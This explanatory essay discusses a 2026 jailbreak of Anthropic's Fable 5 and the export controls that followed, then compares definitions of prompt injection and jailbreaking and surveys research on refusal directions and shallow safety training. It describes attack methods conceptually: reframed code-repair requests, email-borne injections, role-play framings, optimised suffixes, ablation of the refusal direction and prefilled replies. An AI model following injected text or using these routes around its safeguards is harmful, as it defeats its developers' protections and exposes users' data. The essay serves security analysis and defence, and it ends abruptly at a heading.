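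Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws when its safeguards should have prevented this. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models.

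On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A script that Willison (2026) was using to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute received its last reply just before 10 p.m. Washington time.

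#### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic had shown the research to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave three Claude models some code with known flaws and some in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when the researchers asked the models to fix the code instead, they got output that they could turn into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps.

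Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison quotes, that this was just "the model working as intended". She argues that people who defend software need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one specific thing that its safeguards should block. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unblock a wide range of requests. The flaws Fable 5 had identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

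Anthropic later reported that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris had mentioned only scripts for testing repairs, but the two can be much the same, because one way to test a repair is to check whether the attack still works. Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

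#### The government's case

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account that weekend. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. But a source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which drew on Politico's reporting.

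Officials argued that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with the company.

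The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, which much weaker models could match. The administration seems to have worried more about what else someone might get out of a model as capable as Mythos once its safeguards had failed. Amazon's finding was little evidence that anyone could get more, but the worry had some basis, since Anthropic itself expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

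The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. It had also angered security officials by offering Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

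Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that Fable 5's safeguards were, if anything, too sensitive. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions, but told CyberScoop that such decisions required a transparent process with consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

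#### How it ended

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

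Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could get hold of it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to collect reports of security flaws.

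In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in the way of defenders, while the flaws remained.

#### Was it a jailbreak?

Nobody seriously disputed that Fable 5 had helped to fix the code, but people disagreed about whether it should have refused. The answer depends on whose policy one applies.

Suppose the developer of the pancake model sets a filter to block all questions about batter. The developer doesn't mind if people make battered fish, but doesn't trust the filter to tell the difference. A user then finds a wording that gets a recipe for battered fish. The user has got around the filter, but the developer never wanted to keep that recipe secret.

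Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak, saying that the technique got past the safety margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. Moussouris thought the model should help people fix code, so she did not consider it a bypass. The administration wanted the behaviour stopped, and the new classifier was meant to stop it. From then on, the developer clearly intended to block the same repair request.

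The correct response to a request to fix code, unlike the correct label for a photograph, changed with the developer's policy. Before the change, even people who knew the details couldn't agree on the correct response.

### Counting incidents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. In August 2026 it released a new top ten for applications built on language models. Practitioners voted prompt injection into first place, the place it also held in the two previous editions.

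This time the project compared the vote with records of real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and automatic classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 to sort them by type. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on the number of incidents alone.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be true, but the count can't confirm it, because there would also be few records if attacks were rare. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many attacks people attempted, and the databases contain only reported incidents.

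The sources of the data may also matter. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in particular products, so someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse and posts a screenshot is unlikely to add an entry. And if an attacker uses an injection to steal customer records, a classifier could reasonably file the case under sensitive information disclosure, which is second in OWASP's ranking of risks, according to SC Media.

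The figures can't be read as a count of jailbreaks either, because the same conversation could count as an injection in one collection and a jailbreak in another. OWASP's prompt injection category covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer didn't intend, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues treat prompt injection as one of the techniques used in jailbreaks, while Schulhoff and colleagues list the two side by side as kinds of "prompt hacking".

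## Published definitions of prompt injection, and where they place jailbreaks

Published definitions of prompt injection fall into two main types. Under the broad definition, an injection is any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so every jailbreak is an injection. Under the trust-boundary definition, an injection happens only when an application combines untrusted text with trusted instructions and the model acts on the untrusted text as if it were trusted, so only some jailbreaks are injections.

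### OWASP's broad definition

OWASP has no legal authority, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents. OWASP's wording therefore affects what many companies mean by "prompt injection".

The 2025 edition of OWASP's list came out in November 2024. Its first entry, titled *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)* in the Japanese translation, defines prompt injection as a flaw that lets a prompt change the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if people can't see or read the text. The entry calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely.

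The 2025 edition classes jailbreaks as prompt injections but gives different remedies for them. According to the entry, developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in the way they handle input, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Someone who builds an application on another company's model can add those safeguards but usually can't make those updates, so much of the work of preventing jailbreaks falls to the company that makes the model.

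OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. According to Respan, that edition treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, the kind that comes from the user. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make the model violate its safety protocols. Injections in general can use almost any input the model processes, including a web page, an image, a recording, its own intermediate reasoning or a memory saved from an earlier session.

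Oddly, if jailbreaks are confined to direct injection, text that tricks a model into writing racist abuse is a jailbreak when a user types it, but an injection and apparently not a jailbreak when the model reads it on a web page.

The definition also doesn't require an attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the input may come from a legitimate user or a malicious one. Taken literally, this covers too much. If a user asks for the product of two long numbers and the model gets it wrong, the developer didn't intend that, but hardly anyone would call the question a prompt injection. OWASP itself puts wrong answers in a separate category, misinformation. Requiring the input to change the model's behaviour doesn't clearly exclude this case, because a chat model does nothing until it gets input, so it isn't clear what the change should be measured against. Readers probably assume that somebody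 has to be manipulating the model.

Other companies use the term about as broadly. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes the most basic injections as ones that make a chatbot ignore its guardrails and say things it shouldn't. Its example is Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions by telling it to ignore them. That case would also count under the narrower definition, since Liu overrode text that Microsoft had placed before the user's message.

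### Willison's case for a narrower one

Willison, who had given prompt injection its name, objected to the broad usage in a March 2024 post called *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defined prompt injection as attacks on applications that work by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. He wrote that an attack isn't prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. He defined jailbreaking as attacks that try to get past safety filters built into the model itself.

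Joining trusted and untrusted text can't be enough to make something a prompt injection. Chat products normally place a system prompt before the user's message, so every jailbreak of these products would count as an injection, and so would every ordinary question. Willison says the attacks "work by" joining the two kinds of text, so the untrusted text has to do its damage by being treated as part of the instructions.

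Three months later, Willison described an accident that shows how this happens. A programmer had built a demonstration that answered questions using the documentation for one of Willison's programs. Someone asked it for the meaning of life. The software searched the documentation for the most relevant passage, found an example in which a user tells a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and added it to the prompt. The model answered as a gerbil. Text meant as reference material had worked as an instruction, although nobody had attacked the system and there was no refusal to overcome.

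Willison kept the terms apart partly because injection seemed far more serious to him. He thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was embarrassment, when someone tricks a model into saying something awful and posts a screenshot. The worst case was a model helping with a real crime, which he hadn't heard of happening. Injection, however, targets applications, some of which can read private data and act on it. He imagined a personal assistant that searches its owner's email and forwards a flight number on request. A stranger could email the owner asking for the latest sales figures, and the assistant might forward those too.

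This argument now understates the harm a jailbreak can do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had jailbroken Claude and used it to break into organisations' computers, which is much worse than a screenshot. The stakes of an injection also vary. Willison himself pointed out that getting a translation application to talk like a pirate does no real harm. The damage from either attack depends mostly on what the model can do, so the stakes are a weak basis for telling the two apart.

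His argument about filters is stronger. Suppose a company buys a product that detects "prompt injection", but the vendor trained it on jailbreaks. It may catch a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a story that a late grandmother used to tell. It may still let through the email about sales figures, because nothing in that request is suspicious. If the assistant's owner sent the same words, the assistant should obey. The request is an attack because of who wrote it, and a filter can't determine that from the wording alone.

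Willison also worried that confusing the terms led people to dismiss prompt injection. Some users dislike safety filters because they block innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a process on a web server. If these users mistake protection against injection for more censorship, they may not want it, even though they would want an assistant that doesn't send their password-reset emails to strangers.

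Willison conceded that the two attacks overlap a lot. Developers put many safety rules in a system prompt instead of training them into the model. His example was ChatGPT's restrictions on the images it would make with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. A user who overrides such a rule has used prompt injection to get past a safety measure. Jailbreak techniques can also help prompt injection, since Zou and colleagues' suffixes can defeat defences against it, especially those that use another model to detect attacks.

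### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took his test from SQL injection, where an attacker enters a "username" that contains a command. The attack works because the program joins the username to its own command before the database determines where each command begins and ends.

The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. The program first sends the command with a blank where the username will go, and the database works out the command's structure. When the username arrives, the database compares it with the names on record, whatever text the username contains. The database therefore searches for a user whose name is the attacker's text, and finds none.

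A chat model does not settle the structure of the instructions before it sees the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security flaws in applications built on language models to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry similarly says there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

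David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), however, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He had noticed that many people with experience in web security thought the two flaws were alike, which might lead them to expect a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. That fix enforces a distinction that databases already make between commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token, so methods that mark some text as data, or train the model to give instructions priority, try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

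David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and suggests comparing it instead to a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than the person using it and can be tricked into using that authority on the person's behalf. For instance, an office printing service that can open every file on the network might print the payroll for an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The service can prevent this by checking whether the employee is allowed to open the file. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because no such check makes it safe, so developers have to limit the damage it can do when it is tricked.

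One way of doing so, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is to give a model no more privileges than a person has while it is processing that person's text. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

This rule separates the two kinds of attack rather well. It would stop the stranger from getting the sales figures, because strangers may not send email from the owner's account. It would not stop the kitchen play, because the model needs no privileges to write a pancake recipe.

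Willison's definition can hold even if the comparison with SQL fails. It depends on which text the developer trusts, and a developer can trust one piece of text over another even if the model can't tell them apart. David C also defines prompt injection in terms of joined text, as developers combining their instructions with untrusted content and then treating the reply as if a robust boundary had separated the two. This definition places the flaw in the application's design, whereas most others describe what an attacker does.

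### Why Schulhoff changed his mind

Sander Schulhoff, who led the HackAPrompt competition, used to consider jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he explains that he took injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking a chatbot into breaking a company's terms of service. He couldn't find clear, agreed definitions while writing the competition paper, so he relied on what seemed to be the consensus.

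Schulhoff changed his mind after a discussion on X about an invisible-text attack published by Riley Goodside. Pliny the Prompter, a jailbreaker, asked whether the attack was really prompt injection. Willison explained how he distinguished injection from jailbreaking, and Kai Greshake, whom Schulhoff credits with introducing indirect injection, drew a diagram. Schulhoff then redefined prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as getting past a model's safety mechanisms, which doesn't require overriding any instructions in the prompt. He also came to attribute injection to the design of current models, which can't distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's text, and jailbreaking partly to gaps in training.

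Schulhoff's definitions don't cleanly separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. At one point he says that jailbreaking involves a model with no developer instructions, but his first example is a DAN prompt in ChatGPT, which has instructions from its developer. His example of injection is a website that recommends books to suit a customer's personality. Instead of a description, the customer enters a command to threaten the president. A model that obeys departs from the website's instruction and probably also writes something it was trained to refuse, so the example fits both definitions.

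Schulhoff accepts that both prompt injection and jailbreaking can produce hate speech or bomb-making instructions. He stopped treating one as a subset of the other because they produce such output in different ways. That reason supports the distinction only if the terms are meant to describe how an attack works. Someone who classifies attacks by the harm they do could read the same discussion on X and keep the old view.

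### Two catalogues that keep separate entries

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls. If the attacker is the system's main user, the attack is a "direct prompting attack". This category contains direct prompt injection, where the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt, and jailbreaking, where the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. An attack can be either or both. Indirect prompt injection is a separate category because the attacker controls something the model reads, such as a web page.

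NIST doesn't keep to this scheme everywhere, even though its document is meant to settle the terminology. Another passage describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override the system prompt, and a diagram of a company's AI system puts both terms under a single label, "Prompt Injection/Jailbreaking".

The American research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS defines *LLM Prompt Injection* broadly, as the use of malicious prompts to make a model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. Jailbreaks have their own entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, rather than being listed under prompt injection. This entry covers getting a model to ignore its safety behaviour and produce what it is meant to withhold, whether by prompting or by modifying the model's weights or safety mechanisms.

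MITRE's jailbreaks can't be a subtype of its injections, because its definition of a jailbreak includes altering the model's weights, which doesn't require a prompt. A broad definition of injection therefore covers every jailbreak only if the definition of a jailbreak is limited to inputs. MITRE's two entries still overlap, since PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists producing harmful content as one purpose of direct injection.

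| Source | Date | What makes something prompt injection | Where jailbreaks belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | March 2024 | The attack works by joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt | Separate, with a lot of overlap |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | November 2024 | A prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways | A form of prompt injection |
| Learn Prompting | December 2024 | Untrusted input overrides the developer's instructions | Separate, but able to cause the same harms |
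| NIST | March 2025 | A user's instructions follow more trusted ones (direct), or the attacker controls material the model reads (indirect) | A direct prompting attack that can overlap with direct injection |
| David C (NCSC) | December 2025 | Developers join their instructions to untrusted content and rely on a boundary that the model doesn't enforce | Not discussed |
| OWASP, 2026 edition, as Respan reports it | August 2026 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend | A subset of direct injection |
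| MITRE | Undated | Malicious prompts make the model act in unintended ways | A separate entry, which also covers changes to the weights |

### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. The second column of the next table shows whether an input got the model to produce something its developer had trained it to refuse. The last column gives the input's classification under NIST's definitions.

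| Case | Jailbreak? | Broad definition | Trust-boundary definition | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a prohibited recipe by asking for a kitchen play, from a model with no system prompt | Yes | Injection | Not an injection | Jailbreak |
| A user gets a shop's assistant to help with homework, against the shop's rules | No | Injection | Injection | Direct prompt injection, and arguably a jailbreak |
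| A web page makes an assistant forward its owner's email | No | Injection | Injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| A web page makes an assistant print racist abuse | Yes | Injection | Injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| Someone retrains a model so that it stops refusing | No, since there is no input | Not an injection | Not an injection | Fine-tuning circumvention |

The two definitions disagree about the kitchen play. The model's only input is the user's text, so there are no trusted instructions for that text to displace. Strictly speaking, the play doesn't meet OWASP's wording either, because that refers to the developer of an application and there isn't one here. OWASP counts jailbreaks of this kind, so it must be accepting the model's developer in place of an application's.

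Only the shop's rules forbid the homework, as with the supermarket's limerick. NIST may still count this as a jailbreak, because it includes system prompts among the technical restrictions that an attacker can get around. "Untrusted" is a slightly misleading word for a customer's message, because the shop wants its assistant to do what customers ask, within limits. The customer's request becomes an injection when the assistant ranks it above the shop's instructions.

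If the customer instead asks about fractions without trying to override anything, and the assistant helps, the broad definition still applies because the shop didn't want the assistant to do this. It is less clear whether the trust-boundary definition applies, because the assistant may have treated the question as within the rules.

All the definitions classify the forwarded email the same way. This is probably why the example is so popular, but it also makes the example a poor test of any definition.

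The page that produces racist abuse is both a jailbreak and an injection. The attacker needs the assistant to follow the page's commands and to write something the model was trained to refuse. Blocking either step would stop the attack. NIST and OWASP's 2026 edition avoid applying both labels by reserving "jailbreak" for attacks by the user, but someone studying why refusals fail would have good reason to count this page as a jailbreak too.

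Retraining falls outside both definitions of injection. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 edition puts it under data and model poisoning, and NIST gives it a class of its own. Only MITRE would call the result a jailbreak.

The answer to whether jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection therefore depends on the definition. Let J be the set of jailbreaks, B the set of injections under the broad definition, and T the set under the trust-boundary definition. Then

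J ⊆ B, but J ⊄ T and T ⊄ J

The first part is true by definition. If a developer meant a model to refuse and an input gets it to comply, that input has made the model behave in a way the developer didn't intend. No experiment could refute this, and for the same reason it doesn't explain how either attack works. The kitchen play establishes the second part, and the forwarded email establishes the third. J and T do share members, such as the page that produces racist abuse.

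### The case for one category

OWASP writes for people who build applications, and for them a single category has real advantages.

The first is that jailbreaks and injections both reach the model as text in the same sequence of tokens. Outside laboratories and programmers' experiments, models usually have a system prompt, and the person responsible for a finished product has to worry about both kinds of attack.

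Attackers also use the same techniques for jailbreaks and prompt injections. NIST observes that many direct prompting methods work for a range of goals, such as obtaining prohibited content, extracting private information or controlling an agent's tools. Gao and colleagues' search for invisible characters could produce both jailbreaks and injections with hardly any change. Cataloguing the two kinds of attack separately would therefore duplicate much of the work. *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, from the security company CrowdStrike, puts more than 185 named techniques into one hierarchy and treats bypassed safety controls as one possible result, along with leaked data and unauthorised actions.

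Finally, OWASP's list has only ten places, so giving jailbreaks their own entry would have meant dropping another. According to Respan, when OWASP revised the list for 2026, it put new risks into existing categories because it thought that thin new ones would fragment the list without improving it.

These are good reasons to discuss the attacks together, but they don't make one a kind of the other. Spam and computer viruses both arrive by email, and a company may well scan for both with one product, but a virus isn't a type of spam. A shared category also doesn't settle how to defend against an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's main advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Taking away an assistant's permission to send email stops it from forwarding the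 sales figures, but doesn't stop it from writing racist abuse for the person using it. Preventing that requires another defense, such as a filter on replies.

### Is refusal training a trusted instruction?

A defender of the subtype view could argue that the kitchen play is an injection even under the trust-boundary definition. The play fell outside that definition because the prompt contained no trusted instructions. But the developer did, in a sense, tell the model not to give out pancake recipes by training it to refuse. If that training counts as a trusted instruction, the play overrides it and is therefore an injection.

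The idea is plausible. Two developers might both want to keep pancake recipes secret. One trains the model to refuse, and the other uses a model without that training and writes the rule in a system prompt. The same prompt about a kitchen play gets the recipe from both models. Calling it a jailbreak in the first case and an injection in the second seems arbitrary, since the rule, the attack and the result are identical. NIST treats safety training and system prompts as similar, listing both as technical restrictions. Willison's admission about DALL-E 3 also supports the idea, since he accepts that developers enforce some safety rules through training and others through system prompts.

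But if all training counts as trusted instructions, the trust-boundary definition becomes as broad as the one it was meant to replace. Developers train models not only to refuse some requests but also to be accurate, to write grammatically and to answer in the user's language, so any input that leads to a wrong answer would override a trusted instruction. A defender of the definition could count only training that enforces an explicit rule, such as a published list of prohibited content. That would exclude inputs that merely cause arithmetic errors, but there seems to be no reason for the restriction except to include jailbreaks.

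The proposal also drops the part of the definition that made it useful to engineers. Willison's test identifies a place in the software where someone joined two pieces of text that a better design might keep apart. There is no such place between the weights and the prompt, because weights aren't text and nobody joins them to the prompt.

Suppose a language model had the equivalent of a parameterised query, so that nothing in an email or web page could work as an instruction. The stranger's request for sales figures would fail, and the gerbil would no longer appear in the answers about the meaning of life. The kitchen play would still succeed, because the user asked for it through the channel meant for instructions, and users are allowed to ask for plays. The model's mistake was failing to recognise the play as a way of getting the recipe.

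This also weakens the comparison between the two developers. Even when the rule against pancake recipes is in the system prompt, the play involves no claim to outrank it. The model could give the rule complete priority and still break it by failing to notice that it applied. So the play is a doubtful case of injection whether or not the rule is in the system prompt. Other jailbreaks do involve a claim to authority. For example, a user might pretend to be the developer and say that the recipe is no longer secret, to get the model to trust the message more than it should. If refusal training counted as a trusted instruction, this would be the most convincing example of a jailbreak that overrides one.

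Whether real models handle these two sorts of jailbreak differently is a question about their internal workings, and rewording a definition can't answer it.

### What usage can settle

It helps to know which definition a writer uses. For example, the claim that prompt injection is the leading risk for applications covers far more attacks under OWASP's definition than under Willison's. Usage can also eventually decide what a word means. Willison accepted this for recent terms in 2024, and wrote that the confusion was already very common and perhaps too late to correct.

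The number of organisations on each side is a poor guide even to usage, because they don't choose their definitions independently. OWASP links its 2026 list to the catalogues of NIST and MITRE, and CrowdStrike presents its taxonomy as a guide to OWASP's top risk. On the other side, Schulhoff adopted his present view after a discussion that included Willison. Some documents fit either definition, such as Anthropic's ban on both attacks in a single clause.

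Usage also can't show whether jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit the same weakness. Biologists once agreed that fungi were plants, but their agreement was not evidence about how fungi feed. If every organisation in the table adopted OWASP's definition, a filter trained on jailbreaks would be no better at detecting a prompt injection worded as a polite email request for the sales figures.

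## Measurements inside the model: do the two attacks share a cause?

Anyone who runs an openly available model can record the numbers it computes while reading a prompt and change them before it replies. Researchers have used both methods to study why refusals fail and why models obey commands hidden in web pages. If the same internal signal goes wrong in both cases, jailbreaks and prompt injections share a cause.

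### Reading and changing hidden states

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer adjusts these numbers, using information from earlier tokens as well, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's list. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer a hidden state.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property of the text from a hidden state. It gives each number h₁, h₂, … a weight and adds up the results:

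score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A higher score means the property is more likely. To make a probe for French, a researcher records hidden states from French and English text, and a program finds the weights that best separate the two. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and b were 0, the state (3, 1) would score 5 and count as French, while (1, 4) would score −2 and count as English. The weights define a direction, and moving a state in that direction raises its score.

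An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by shifting its hidden states along the direction that represents the information, and check whether the output changes.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe how they turned refusal on and off in 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just before the reply. They then subtracted one average from the other:

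r = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless ones

They calculated r at several positions and at every layer, and kept the version that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. When they removed the component along r from every hidden state, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing r changed the scores of the largest models on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points, so it didn't simply damage them.

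Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak, an optimised suffix for the small model Qwen 1.8B. They added it to 128 harmful requests and compared its effect with that of random suffixes of the same length. The refusal signal stayed strong with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of a harmless request with the optimised one. The parts of the model that contributed most to the signal also shifted their attention from the request to the optimised suffix. This is direct evidence of how a jailbreak works, but only for one suffix on one small model.

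Arditi and colleagues also report a result that bears on whether a trained refusal works like a rule in a system prompt. With r removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default one, which includes safety rules. The prompt could apparently still restrain the model through something other than r. Qwen 7B showed no such effect, and the researchers doubt that the wording of the prompts fully explains the difference between the two models.

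Later work has confirmed the basic result but also found more than one refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checked it by steering. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had a similar effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, notes that the original result was for English and describes later research that found families of directions that can control refusal.

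### Recognising harm without refusing

A jailbreak might make a harmful request look harmless to the model, or it might stop the model from refusing a request that still looks harmful. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for the first explanation. The researchers reduced the model's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to the two dimensions along which those states varied most, then plotted jailbreak prompts along the same two dimensions. On Llama 2 7B, plain harmful requests lay 85 units from the centre of the harmless group. Requests with a jailbreak suffix that failed lay 73 units away, and those with a successful suffix lay 46 units away.

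To test whether this movement mattered, Lin and colleagues changed the suffix search to move the hidden state towards the harmless group. The attack's success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%. The pattern was less consistent on Gemma 7B, which barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones to begin with.

Other evidence supports the second explanation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction produced refusals without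 changing whether the models judged the instructions harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model represents the request as harmful.

A signal that is easy to read may still be a poor way to control the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor reading the harm signal detected every harmful request with no false alarms. But when the researchers strengthened the signal, even the best settings restored refusals for only 71–83% of harmful requests and made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones.

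Different jailbreaks may not even share a cause. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes to predict the success of nine kinds of jailbreak and tested them on a tenth kind. The probes' average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. Kumar and Ahuja therefore looked for a separate explanation of each jailbreak. They took the model's hidden states on the jailbreak prompt and replaced small parts with the matching parts from the plain request, which the model refused. On a Llama model, restoring the refusal took about six replacements on average.

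### Refusal in the first few tokens

The refusal direction describes where a model's refusals come from, while Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied when refusal training takes effect. They compared chat models with the base models they came from, using 330 harmful requests that already had harmful answers. At each token of the answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

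D = Σ P_chat(t) × log(P_chat(t) / P_base(t))

The sum covers every token t that could come next, and D is zero when the models give the same probabilities. D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

Even a base model gave mostly safe replies when they began with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started the reply with an apology and "I cannot". Conversely, when they started a chat model's reply with longer and longer parts of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

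Refusal training may leave this gap because its examples rarely include a reply that starts to help and then refuses. People don't naturally write such replies, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately seldom produces harmful openings that further training could correct.

This explains why Zou and colleagues' suffixes only had to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and why a model that usually refuses may comply if a user repeats the request many times. It also adds detail to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. But it can't explain why an assistant forwards an email on a stranger's instructions. The assistant would forward the same email if its owner asked, so the attacker has no refusal to get past.

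Changes to training can make refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order and method of training, and suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm signal gets clearer deep into a harmful reply, but appears mainly when researchers insert the tag that opens the model's turn. The model may therefore have the information it needs to stop but not use it.

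### Who seems to be speaking

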